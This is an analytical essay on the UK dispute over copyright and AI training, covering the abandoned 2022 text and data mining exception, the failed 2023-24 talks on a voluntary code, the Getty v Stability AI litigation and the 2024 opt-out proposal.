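# The failed UK talks on a voluntary AI and copyright code, and the dispute over an opt-out exception

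## UK copyright law on AI training and the abandoned exception of 2022

The UK dispute over AI and copyright is about whether companies may train AI models on books, songs, photographs and news articles without the owners' permission. AI developers, who train models or adapt existing ones, want wide access to this material. Rights holders, such as authors, publishers, record labels and picture agencies, want to decide who uses their works and to charge for licences.

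Four attempts to settle how copyright applies to AI training have failed. In 2022 the government announced a broad exception to copyright, but it dropped the plan the following year. From June 2023 the government's Intellectual Property Office (IPO) chaired talks on a voluntary code, and on 6 February 2024 the government announced that the participants could not agree on one. In December 2024 it proposed a narrower exception that would let rights holders withdraw their works. In 2025 the House of Lords tried to make AI developers disclose what they train on. None of these attempts changed the rules on copying, which still come from the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988.

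### Why training involves copying

Section 16 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lists the acts reserved to the copyright owner, and anyone who does one of them without a licence infringes copyright. Copying is on the list for every kind of work. Section 17 defines copying to include electronic storage in any medium and copies that are "transient or are incidental to some other use of the work", so even a copy held in a computer's memory for a second counts.

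The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several points at which training a large model produces copies. First, someone assembles a dataset, often with a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically. Some datasets contain the material itself, such as Common Crawl's billions of web pages. Others, such as the LAION sets of captioned images, contain only links, so users must download the images themselves. The developer then downloads the data, which puts a copy of each work on its own machines. Before training, it removes duplicates, filters out poor or harmful material and breaks text into small units that it represents as numbers, which may involve more temporary copying on a large scale. Any of this copying that takes place in the UK needs a licence or an exception.

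The contents of the finished model are more contested. During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, according to how well the model predicted each item. Google told the government that generative models are "not databases or information retrieval systems" and hold "learned relationships" between pieces of input. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so on Google's account the weights fall outside it. Other respondents disagreed. Some models do memorise text, and the Publishers Association pointed to evidence of one reproducing text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. Even if Google is right about the finished model, the developer still copied the works during training.

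An exception in copyright law allows a use without the rights holder's permission, and developers have cited two. One of them, section 28A of the 1988 Act, covers temporary copies. The copy must be transient or incidental, be an integral and essential part of a technological process, and have no independent economic significance. Its sole purpose must be to enable either a lawful use of the work or an intermediary's transmission of it between third parties in a network. The section excludes computer programs and databases, which matters for models that learn to write code. Its conditions suit the copies that a browser makes while it displays a page. They are hard to apply to a collection that a developer downloads, cleans and keeps, though a copy that exists only while the model processes it may be more likely to qualify.

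Section 29A of the 1988 Act, which Parliament added in 2014, covers text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other data to find patterns. In this dispute the term includes training AI models. A person with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research and the copy carries an acknowledgement where practicable. The researcher may not pass the copy to anyone else or use it for another purpose unless the owner agrees. Contract terms that forbid such copying are unenforceable. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* states that the section excludes any purpose that makes a profit, directly or indirectly. A university team with a journal subscription can therefore mine the journals for a study of drug side effects, whatever the subscription terms, but a company that wants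 to do the same for a product needs a licence.

### Training abroad and the Getty case

Copyright is territorial, so these rules apply only to copying in the UK. Large AI firms told the UK Government that they train their foundation models elsewhere, usually in the United States. There they rely on fair use, a defence that American courts decide case by case by weighing the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market.

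US courts have not settled whether fair use covers AI training. By March 2026 more than 70 copyright cases had reportedly begun, most of them involving fair use. That September a federal appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters, rejecting the fair use defence of an AI company that had copied protected material for training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The defendant was a defunct legal research start-up, and the judges specified that the case did not involve generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. Lawyers expect the pending generative AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

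A foreign court can also apply American law when the training took place in the United States. In 2026 the Munich regional court heard a claim by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. The court spent 30 pages on fair use to judge training done in the United States, and found infringement, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

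Because copyright is territorial, UK law most constrains firms that cannot move their training abroad. Many British start-ups fine-tune models that others trained abroad, which means training them further on smaller, specialist datasets. The UK Government thinks these firms are less likely to be able to do this work in another country, and small developers may lack the resources to research foreign law. Large developers can train their models wherever the law suits them, although computing capacity and energy costs also influence the choice.

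Rights holders have difficulty proving that training took place in the UK, and *Getty Images v Stability AI* is the leading example. Getty, a picture agency, sued the company behind Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. During the trial, Getty withdrew its claim about training. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty had admitted there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

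That left a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies rather than making them. A person who imports, possesses or deals in an infringing copy is liable if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. Under section 27, an article that someone has imported into the UK, or proposes to import, also counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stability AI would have infringed its copyright in the photographs if it had trained the model in Britain, and that the weights were therefore an infringing copy when they arrived in the UK, whether or not they contained any photograph. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that Getty did not argue that the model was, or contained, a copy of its pictures.

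Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in the High Court case *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) on 4 November 2025. She accepted that a trained model could in principle be an "article", and so an infringing copy, even if its developer had trained it abroad. But she found that Stability's model was not an infringing copy because, although training alters the weights, the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Similarly, a student who unlawfully photocopies a textbook does not infringe again by writing an essay that reproduces none of it.

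The ruling leaves room for a claimant who can show that a particular model contains its works. Roughly this happened in Munich, where the court held that Suno's model had memorised songs because people could get the originals back out of it, and compared the model to a compressed music file. The Munich decision contradicts the English ruling less directly than The Freelance claims, since Getty never tried to prove that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs.

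In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, no UK court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model, and she thought the answer could affect software in general. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* gives November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December, so the High Court's reading stands for now.

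A win for Getty would expose developers to liability if they train models abroad without licences and then bring them into Britain. It might affect fewer developers than rights holders hope because, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, the weights enter the UK only when someone downloads the model. With the web version, the weights stay on servers abroad and users only send requests to them, which would presumably not infringe. If so, a developer could avoid liability on this point by offering its model only as an online service, as many already do.

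### The exception of 2022

The first attempt at reform began before most of these lawsuits. From 29 October 2021 to 7 January 2022, the IPO consulted on AI and intellectual property, covering works without a human author, text and data mining, and patents for inventions devised by AI, according to The IPKat's *UK Government will introduce a new text and data mining copyright exception* (2022). The options for mining were to leave the law alone, improve licensing, extend section 29A to commercial research, or create an exception for any purpose, with or without an opt-out. An opt-out would let a rights holder remove a work from the exception by making a statement.

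On 28 June 2022 the government published its decision and the views of 61 participants, including trade associations, academics and libraries, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* (2022). The government chose the broadest option, which would allow text and data mining for any purpose with no opt-out. It said in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, that anyone with lawful access to protected material should be able to analyse it without further permission from the owner. Rights holders would not be able to exclude mining by contract or charge for a mining licence.

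The plan kept section 29A's requirement of lawful access and its ban on contracting out, but removed the limit to non-commercial research. That made lawful access the main safeguard. A publisher with a paywall could still have set the subscription price, but could not have charged a subscribed developer extra for training a model. The safeguard would have protected photographers and newspapers with work on open websites much less, because every visitor has lawful access to such pages. They could have excluded developers only by closing the pages to readers as well.

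The IPO mainly wanted to save developers and researchers time and money. They would no longer have to seek permission from many separate owners or pay a second fee for material they could already read. The IPO also expected the exception to make the UK more attractive to firms that mine data, and to benefit researchers, libraries and journalists as well as AI companies. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and the creative industries* quotes the government's hope that UK copyright law would be "among the most innovation-friendly in the world". An opt-out would have worked against these aims, because developers would have had to check which works owners had withdrawn and negotiate to use them.

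Other jurisdictions already allowed some text and data mining. Linklaters' *UK Government announces new copyright exception for commercial text and data mining* cited Japan, which had permitted some mining for more than a decade, and the EU, whose rule for commercial mining lets rights holders opt out. Japan's exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice rights holders. Singapore's exception is perhaps the closest to the UK proposal. It requires lawful access and does not distinguish between commercial and non-commercial use.

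The creative industries objected that the plan would take away income and control and give them nothing in exchange. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, chief executive of the trade body UK Music, said the whole music industry was united against proposals that would have "paved the way for music laundering". The worry was that a developer could train on recordings without paying for that use, then sell a product that competes with them. Opponents could also cite international treaties, which allow exceptions only in certain special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. An exception for mining for any purpose is arguably too broad to be a special case, and it arguably conflicts with normal exploitation because it would end the fees some publishers already charged for mining licences.

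By October 2022 ministers were reconsidering the exception. The UK had changed prime minister twice since the June announcement, and it is hard to tell how much of the rethink was due to the objections and how much to the turnover in government. In January 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the plan "misguided" and urged the government to pause it immediately, saying it took too little account of the harm to the creative industries.

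The government's retreat became public on 1 February 2023, in a non-binding Commons debate that the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney had secured. George Freeman, the minister responsible for intellectual property, said that "these proposals were not correct" and promised a deeper consultation, as reported in UK Music's *Cross-party MPs support against copyright exception leads to key ministerial announcement* (2023). He also accepted that neither the evidence the government had received nor the views of the creative sector supported the plan, according to The Freelance's *UK government pauses free mining for robots*. This was awkward because the government had announced the exception as the outcome of a consultation. Ministers had never put a bill before Parliament, so there was nothing to repeal and Section 29A stayed as it was. Within months, the IPO was asking developers and rights holders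 to write a voluntary code together.

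## The talks on a voluntary code, June 2023 to February 2024

The idea of a code came from a review that Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, led into how the UK regulates new technology. In *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, Vallance (2023) concluded from talks with industry that the UK had 12 to 24 months to become one of the top places in the world to build AI companies. He recommended that the government announce a clear policy on intellectual property and generative AI, which produces text, images, music or computer code.

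Vallance also proposed a policy close to the exception that ministers had disowned a few weeks earlier. He wanted the government to find ways to allow mining for any purpose, including mining publicly available works in copyright. Copyright would then apply to the models' output. He recommended a code of practice and a requirement to label images that AI had made or altered.

In *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance’s Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (15 March 2023), ministers accepted all of Vallance's recommendations. But his formal recommendation on generative AI was only that the government take a clear position, so accepting it did not commit them to the position he favoured. They did not say whether text and data mining should be allowed regardless of purpose. They promised that the IPO would produce a code by the summer, with guidance to help AI firms get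 access to copyright works and protections for rights holders, such as labels on generated material.

Under the response, a firm that committed to the code could also expect "a reasonable licence offered by a rights holder" in return. By the end of June, licensing had become the code's stated purpose. The IPO's web page, *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023), described the aim as making licences for data mining more available. Vallance had wanted a simple way for developers to use copyright material, but the code would help them get permission to use it, presumably for a fee.

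It is not clear how the government could have kept its side of this bargain. A copyright owner can normally refuse to license a work, and a voluntary code would not bind owners who stayed out of it. The response did not explain who would decide whether a licence was reasonable, or what a developer could do if no offer came. A licence was also worth little to a developer that trained its models in the United States and believed fair use covered the training.

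### The working group

The IPO chaired the group that was to write the code, and chose its members after consulting industry bodies. They included Getty Images, the BBC, UK Music, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Stability AI, according to the copyright scholar Alina Trapova in Wolters Kluwer's *UK’s short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI*. UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds research, spoke for academics. Officials from the culture department, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the competition regulator attended as observers. (This group is distinct from the technical working group on copyright and AI whose terms of reference the government published in December 2025.)

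The group first met on 5 June 2023. Its terms of reference, summarised in Slaughter and May's *Code of Practice on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, covered copyright, database rights, performers' rights and moral rights. Members were to identify creators' concerns about AI and the barriers AI developers faced in getting access to works, then suggest ways to deal with both. They were also to set out what each side could expect of the other and write down good practice. According to Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property* (2023), a web page republishing parliamentary proceedings, a minister, Paul Scully, told Parliament in July that the IPO had met representatives of performers, AI firms and AI users as part of the work.

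Members met under a version of the Chatham House rule, so they could not tell outsiders who had said what. Under the terms of reference, they were also not asked to endorse the group's output, either personally or on behalf of their employers. This probably made it easier to speak freely, but it also meant that even if members had agreed on a code, companies such as OpenAI and Getty would still have had to be persuaded to sign it.

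The government left most of the responsibility with the two industries. According to the terms of reference, industry "can, and should, seek to fix" the problem "itself". The IPO said on its web page that legislation "could be considered" if the parties did not agree on a code or did not adopt it.

### Missed deadlines

The summer deadline was unrealistic for a group that first met in June. In August, Pinsent Masons' *UK AI copyright code expected this autumn* gave autumn as the new target. At some point the group asked the IPO for more time to prepare a draft, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament.

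The autumn target slipped too. Pinsent Masons (2024) reported that the group last met as a whole on 12 October 2023, little more than four months after its first meeting. On 9 November, the IPO's chief executive told its steering board that challenges remained on the links between AI and intellectual property, and that "some political input and direction" would be needed (Intellectual Property Office, *Steering Board Meeting Note*, 2023). The minutes do not name the code, but it was the agency's main project on the subject. The remark suggests that officials doubted they could settle the matter without ministers.

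On 28 November, nearly seven weeks after that last full meeting, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government was still working with the group and "pushing hard" for a voluntary agreement, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He had hoped to have the code by the end of the year, but both sides had asked him not to go ahead until they had argued the matter out. The group was still trying to develop principles that it "may or may not" be able to work with, and would then have to turn them into a code. Five months after the first deadline had been due to start running out, the members had apparently not agreed on the basics. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, told him that agreement seemed further away than he might hope.

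The IPO said in early December that it still intended to finish by the end of the year, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK government seeks AI copyright code conclusion in December*. It did not finish, and the group never met in 2024. On 5 February the Financial Times reported that the government had shelved the code. Ministers confirmed this the next day in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to a consultation. They wrote that the group had been a "valuable forum" for sharing views but would not be able to agree on an effective voluntary code.

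### What the two sides wanted

Nobody outside the group can say with confidence what its members offered or refused. In an answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister declined to publish the minutes, citing commercial confidentiality and saying the government was still considering the policy. The IPO published the terms of reference and the list of members but no agendas, drafts or notes.

Freedom of information requests might eventually reveal more, though the IPO has partly refused at least one in this area. It released some papers about the 2022 exception but withheld others on grounds that included international relations and the development of policy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on such disputes, upheld the complaint about the policy ground but rejected the others (ICO, *Intellectual Property Office*, 2025). No comparable release about the 2023 meetings appears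 to be public.

The parties' positions therefore have to come from what they said elsewhere. Pinsent Masons reported that AI developers told the Lords committee they had a right to mine "publicly available and legally accessed works" without a licence. They also warned that limiting the data could produce biased or poorly performing models. Publishers complained to the same committee of infringement on a massive scale, and some feared for independent journalism. But a 2023 parliamentary report noted that some in the creative industries wanted to work with the AI sector on a licensing framework, according to Bird & Bird's *UK Parliamentary committees highlight ongoing copyright challenges for AI policy*.

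A third group favoured wide access to data for reasons other than building commercial models. During the talks, Creative Commons, Wikimedia UK and Research Libraries UK signed an open letter asking the IPO to say whether the code would make public and legally accessed data available for AI training and analysis, according to National Technology News' *Open letter urges government to clarify whether public data will be used*. A code devoted to licences would have been of little use to them if it assumed that mining public web pages required a licence.

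The government asked the two sides to agree on terms for licences without settling their disagreement over when the law required a developer to have one. Camrose told the committee in November that copying a protected work generally infringes copyright unless the owner has given permission or an exception applies. This was an orthodox summary of the 1988 Act, and it favoured the rights holders. But he added that the answer could vary a great deal with the model, because copyright protects creative content and not the information within it. When Stowell asked for a formal statement of the government's interpretation, he was reluctant to commit to one because a statement that suited one use might not suit another.

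### Why they could not agree

That disagreement is probably the main reason the talks failed. Suppose a developer has trained a model on a publisher's archive without permission. If it needed a licence, the two can negotiate a price. If it didn't, the developer owes nothing, and signing a code based on licensing might look like an admission that it had infringed copyright. For the publisher, if the law already requires permission, a code that obliges it to offer a licence on "reasonable" terms takes away its right to refuse.

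Both sides also had alternatives to a code. Large developers could keep training abroad, and large rights holders could sue or negotiate their own deals. Slaughter and May noted that, by the summer of 2023, the Financial Times was reporting direct talks between some media and AI companies. Smaller publishers and individual artists had less chance of getting such deals, so a standard arrangement might have mattered more to them. In December, Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, questioned whether there was any middle ground that did not favour one side.

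A credible threat of legislation might have changed these calculations, but the government made legislation sound unlikely. In March 2023 it said that legislation "may" follow if the parties failed to agree. In November Camrose told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he very much hoped legislation would not be needed, and that it risked driving developers to countries where the UK had no control. He may well have been right about that risk, but by mentioning it he showed developers that the government was afraid to legislate.

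Ministers also never said which side the threatened legislation would favour if the talks failed. After the retreat from the 2022 exception, a developer might have guessed that new legislation would be strict, while a publisher could worry that ministers would revive the exception under another name. Either side could therefore hold out in the hope that Parliament would give it a better deal than the working group would.

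Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, challenged the decision to rely on a voluntary agreement. She argued that other kinds of copyright infringement had needed clear law and asked why AI should be different. Camrose conceded that this was a fair point in principle, but said that AI copies far more, far faster, and that a developer can move its training to another country more easily than most infringers can move their business. This is a reason to doubt that a UK law would work alone, but it gives little reason to expect a voluntary code to do better, since developers could decline to sign it.

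Litigation between members may have made compromise harder. Getty was suing Stability AI while both sat in the group, and either could have worried that a concession in the talks would weaken its case. But the rules on attribution and endorsement reduced that risk, and the lawsuit involved only two members. It may have had a larger effect by encouraging everyone to wait. Camrose told the committee that the government was waiting for the courts' interpretation, then said a few minutes later that he did not want to give that impression. Waiting would not have helped much, because Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial.

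Trapova blames the way the IPO ran the process. It had invited public responses to its 2021 consultation, but it never issued an open call for members of the working group. Getty and Stability AI got seats although neither had responded to that consultation. Trapova could not tell whether anyone in the group represented particular types of licence, such as Creative Commons, which lets the public reuse creators' work on set conditions. She also could not tell how UK Research and Innovation gathered the views of the academics it spoke for. She contrasts this with the US Copyright Office, which livestreamed four listening sessions on AI to nearly 4,000 viewers and received more than 10,000 responses to its consultation.

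Her complaint about accountability is a good one. Because nobody published a record, outsiders cannot tell whether the group came close to agreement or which proposals it had already rejected. But her complaint is less convincing as an explanation of why the talks failed. The American exercise gathered opinions, which is much easier than getting rival companies to agree. Negotiators often need privacy to explore concessions, and more members would have meant more interests to reconcile. An open process would have helped the public understand the dispute, but I doubt it would have persuaded a developer to pay for something it believed it could lawfully use for free.

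### Transparency and the reaction in Parliament

After the talks failed, ministers took over the work from the IPO. According to the UK government's February response, the science and culture departments would lead "a period of engagement" with both sectors and explore ways for rights holders to find out whether developers had used their work. The government promised further proposals soon but gave no date.

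Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, told the Lords committee that afternoon that the talks had found some "commonality" on transparency, as Pinsent Masons reported, and that the government now had "a pathway forward" built around it. She said she did not want to rush out a policy that damaged either sector. The government could still legislate if other methods failed, she said, and she planned to raise the subject with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

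This was the only substantive gain that ministers claimed for the talks, and its value is unclear. A developer that supports transparency may mean only a general description of its sources, such as "publicly available web pages". A photographer who wants to know whether a model was trained on her pictures needs much more detail. Donelan did not say which kind of disclosure the group had discussed. Disclosure also would not settle whether a developer had to pay. Cerys Wyn Davies, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed the new focus on transparency but wanted the government to explain soon whether rights holders would get any money. Her colleague Dennis thought the new focus was unlikely to comfort rights holders.

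On 2 February, four days before the announcement, the Lords committee published a report on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Tobitt's *Copyright, news and gen AI* (2024), it warned that the government "cannot sit on its hands" for a decade while the courts built up case law. The report's summary, reproduced in the Copyright Agency's *UK Parliamentary report on Gen AI urges copyright compliance and licensing* (2024), accused some technology firms of using protected material without permission and "reaping vast financial rewards".

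The committee wanted the government to publish its view on whether copyright law protected rights holders well enough, much the same request that Camrose had resisted in November. It said that if the talks had not produced a result by spring, ministers should prepare to resolve the dispute themselves, with legislation if necessary. The peers also proposed that developers disclose whether their crawlers were collecting material for AI training, and that rights holders have a way to check training data. They suggested that the government help create larger collections of licensed, high-quality data for developers.

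The department rejected the report's findings in a statement on the day the report came out. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Stowell asked Donelan why, and the minister replied that the two had a lot in common but did not align perfectly. World IP Review's *UKIPO launches revolutionary patent filing and AI tool* reported that the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee had attacked the government's "woolly words" on copyright. K&L Gates' *The UK fails to agree to a voluntary code of practice* called the collapse a disappointment to many.

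Three months later, the promised proposals had still not appeared. In a Lords debate on 9 May 2024, the government said only that it was working with the culture department on a way forward (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Stowell told the House that the government's reluctance to take a clear position was allowing "problematic business models" to become entrenched (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2024).

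## The opt-out exception proposed in December 2024

Conservative ministers had published no new proposals by the time Labour won the general election in July 2024. The new government ran its own consultation from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It preferred a new exception for text and data mining that would let rights holders opt their works out. This was Labour's plan, though some accounts credit it to the Conservatives, who had left office five months before the consultation opened. The exception the Conservatives proposed in 2022 had no opt-out.

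Labour ministers thought the existing law served neither side. The government's consultation paper, *Copyright and AI* (2024), said that rights holders struggled to control or charge for the use of their works, while leading developers trained their models in countries with clearer or more permissive rules. Unlike Viscount Camrose a year earlier, the ministers did not want to wait for the courts, which they thought might never provide enough certainty.

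The government set three objectives: control, access and transparency. Control meant that rights holders should be able to decide whether AI models use their works and seek payment for that use. Access meant that developers should be able to train on large volumes of online material easily and lawfully. Transparency meant clearer law and more openness from developers about what they train on and what their models produce. Control and access conflict because developers cannot freely use works that rights holders withhold.

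### The four options

The paper set out four options, numbered 0 to 3. Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a harbour on her own website. A travel magazine pays to show it on its site, and a blogger copies it without asking. A company wants to train a commercial image generator on every picture it can collect from the web.

Option 0 was to leave the law unchanged. If the company copies the picture in the UK, it needs a licence, whichever site it uses. But the photographer may never find out about the copying, and UK law does not cover it if the company trains its model in the United States.

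Under option 1, developers would need an express licence in every case, and firms that served British customers could not avoid this by training abroad. The company would need the photographer's permission even if it trained the model in California. The government feared that developers would keep their most capable models out of the UK, and that licensing might not increase.

Option 2 was a broad exception with few or no restrictions, similar to the 2022 plan. The company could copy the picture without asking or paying. To prevent this, the photographer would have to take the picture off the open web and persuade the magazine to do the same. The government accepted that the option would deprive rights holders of control and payment, and might be hard to reconcile with international treaties.

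Option 3, which the government preferred, would let the company copy the picture unless the photographer had reserved her rights. If she had done so on her own site, the company would need a licence to use that copy. The government had not settled some questions, including whether the company could still take the picture from the magazine or the blog.

### How option 3 would have worked

Like the 2022 plan, the exception would have covered mining for any purpose by anyone with lawful access to a work. But rights holders could have opted out. For online works, they would have had to reserve their rights in a machine-readable form, meaning a signal that a crawler can detect automatically. Where several people owned rights in a work, as with many songs, any one of them could have reserved the work. A developer that ignored a valid reservation would have infringed copyright.

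The government also wanted developers to reveal more about their training material, and said it would not introduce the exception without "robust" transparency measures. The exception would also not start until rights holders and developers of all sizes had effective tools for making and reading rights reservations.

The government modelled the exception on Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which allows text and data mining for any purpose unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the work. Article 3 separately covers mining by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. In a case against LAION, the group behind the collections of image links, courts in Hamburg have held that Article 4 covers copying works to analyse them and assemble a training dataset. But the government conceded that it was not always clear what counted as a valid reservation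 in the EU, or whether the rule had led to more licensing. It hoped to do better by standardising the signals that rights holders use to reserve their works.

The most widely used signal was robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to stay away from. According to the consultation paper, over half of news publishers already used it to block the main generative AI crawlers. But it applies to whole sites, not individual works, and it does not let an owner allow one use, such as search indexing, while refusing another, such as generative AI. The photographer also cannot change the file on the magazine's site. She could attach a notice to the image file itself, but developers did not consistently look for such notices. Another possibility was a central list such as Spawning's "Do Not Train" registry, which developers can check regardless of where they got the picture.

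The government thought it "may be desirable" for a reservation to cover other copies of the same work. The company would then have to recognise and exclude the harbour picture on the magazine's site, even if an editor had cropped it. If the reservation didn't cover other copies, the company could lawfully use that one even though the photographer had reserved her rights correctly. The blogger's copy raised the separate question of what "lawful access" meant. Some respondents found the term ambiguous, and rights holders insisted that it excluded pirated material.

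The transparency duty was just as unsettled. Ministers suggested that developers might have to disclose particular works and datasets, identify their crawlers or keep records. They also cited the EU's AI Act, which requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. Such a summary might not help the photographer find her picture.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

On 13 January 2025, with six weeks of the consultation left, the UK government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford. The government had commissioned the plan as one of its first acts in office, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*. Clifford recommended that the UK reform its text and data mining rules so that they were "at least as competitive as the EU", arguing that uncertainty about intellectual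 property was hindering innovation. He also proposed a copyright-cleared set of British media that the UK could license to developers around the world.

Neither option 0 nor option 1 would have matched the EU's rules by Clifford's standard. So when Keir Starmer, the prime minister, said he would take forward all the recommendations, he seemed to rule out half the options. Complete Music Update (2025) concluded that ministers had already made their choice. In its formal response, however, the UK government wrote "Agree" beside most of Clifford's recommendations, but beside his copyright recommendation it wrote only that it had launched a consultation. The consultation paper had already named option 3 as the preferred choice, so the plan revealed little new about what ministers wanted. But it probably made it harder to persuade creators that their responses could change the outcome.

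The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, a group of more than 30 trade bodies formed the previous month, objected to following the EU's approach, according to The Bookseller's *Creative Rights in AI Coalition criticises government for blindly following EU stance*. Its statement, in the Association of Online Publishers' *AI Opportunities Action Plan Creative Rights in AI Coalition warns against mirroring*, denied that UK law was uncertain, arguing that commercial mining plainly requires a licence and that the only uncertainty was over who had used works without one. This is largely right about commercial copying in the UK, but less convincing about models that developers train abroad and bring into the country, as the *Getty* case later showed.

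### The arguments over opting out

Some creators rejected the opt-out in principle. UK Music told the government that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". Copyright law already allows some uses without consent, including quotation and non-commercial text and data mining, which a supporter of the exception could cite as precedents. But those exceptions are much narrower than one that lets a company build a commercial product that competes with the works it copied.

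Critics objected on practical grounds that small creators would find it hardest to opt out. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, photographers and other creators, called the task "significantly burdensome" for individuals and "impossible" for large volumes of work. Many people used a template response to argue that small creators were the least likely to reserve their rights and the most vulnerable to competition from AI. To address this, the government wanted better tools for opting out. It also wanted collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many creators, to be able to reserve their members' rights.

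Better tools would not have settled what happens when a creator opts out after their work has been copied. If the photographer opts out in June, a company that copied her picture in May may already have trained a model on it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2025) warned that it was unclear how anyone would identify, label or erase the works of creators who opted out. Alina Trapova, in a response for University College London, asked whether opting out should affect mining that had already taken place.

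Developers wanted to check for rights reservations only once, when they collected the data. OpenAI feared that it would otherwise have to check again before every training run, remove any newly reserved works and retrain. Rights holders wanted a reservation to follow a work everywhere and bind every developer. Each side wanted the other to keep track of billions of copies.

Technology companies also disagreed among themselves. TechUK, their trade body, said some of its members saw option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" to stay competitive. Several developers of large models opposed it and preferred option 2. They thought that if opting out became easy, so many rights holders would do it that option 3's exception would have little effect. Google supported a modified version of option 3, with a separate exception for research, and said that rights holders should have "choice and control" through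 existing tools such as robots.txt. Relying on existing tools would have been simpler for developers, but it would not have helped the photographer with the copy on the magazine's site.

### Why the number of reservations mattered

These objections implied opposite outcomes, which the UK Government set out as two scenarios in its 2026 report. In the first, rights holders reserve a large share of works. Training a large general model often takes billions of items, so developers could not collect enough under the exception and would still need licences, much as under option 0. In the second, few rights holders opt out, because doing so is difficult or their works appear on too many sites. Developers could then use most of the open web without paying, much as under option 2, and rights holders trying to sell licences would be "competing with free".

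The government had hoped that publishers of valuable material would reserve their rights and sell licences, while developers used the rest, which was "usually lower value", under the exception. This might have worked for a newspaper group with lawyers and technical staff, but whether a work was reserved would have depended on its owner's resources as well as its value. If a good photographer never learned how to opt out, developers could have used the pictures without a licence, even if they were valuable.

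The government's promise to wait for effective tools also posed a problem. If opting out became easier, rights holders would probably withdraw more works, and the exception would offer developers less. Poor tools would have left more works available but failed the creators the opt-out was meant to protect. A study for the European Parliament (2025) ranked an unpaid exception with opt-outs as the worst policy it considered, because opt-outs reduce the supply of existing works and the exception provides no money for new ones. It favoured a compulsory licence, under which developers could use works without individual permission but would pay a rate set by a regulator.

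Even a generous exception might not have brought much AI training to the UK, because large developers could still train abroad. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology firms, argued that developers would train on British works whether or not the owners opted out, and the UK would miss the economic benefit. This is a good reason to doubt that an opt-out would protect creators from foreign developers. It also weakens the case for the exception, since those developers would have had little reason to move to the UK. Small British firms that could not afford to train models abroad had more to gain from the exception.

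### The economic estimates

In *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025), a study commissioned by the technology trade body CCIA, Europe Economics estimated that the UK would attract £1.0 billion to £2.0 billion less investment in 2025 without an exception for commercial text and data mining. It assumed that with an exception, the UK would keep its usual 2 per cent of global AI investment, or $6.4 billion, of which $4.3 billion depended on mining. Without one, it assumed the part dependent on mining would stay flat or fall, leaving it between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion. Smaller losses in fields such as academic research and finance made up the rest of the estimated loss.

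The gap therefore comes mostly from assuming that investors would respond strongly to copyright law. To estimate how much investment depended on mining, the consultants used a poll of 500 people working in or investing in British AI, many of whom presumably stood to gain from an exception. The study also assumed an effective exception and took no position on opt-outs, so it provides little evidence about option 3 in particular.

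Public First, a consultancy working for Microsoft, produced much larger figures. It surveyed 1,000 businesses and modelled how rules on text and data mining might affect the use of AI across the economy. It predicted that AI would add about £510 billion to the economy by 2035 under a broad exception. The gain would be £60 billion smaller with an opt-out and transparency duties, and £220 billion smaller if developers needed a licence for all copyright material.

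Public First's larger estimate of the loss assumes that strict copyright rules would leave British businesses with fewer or worse AI tools. Yet commercial text and data mining in the UK already generally required a licence, and 91 per cent of the large businesses in Public First's own survey had used AI at least once. CCIA's *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025), from the same side of the dispute, argued that an exception would affect where developers train models more than whether people in the UK use them. If that is right, Public First's figure is probably much too high.

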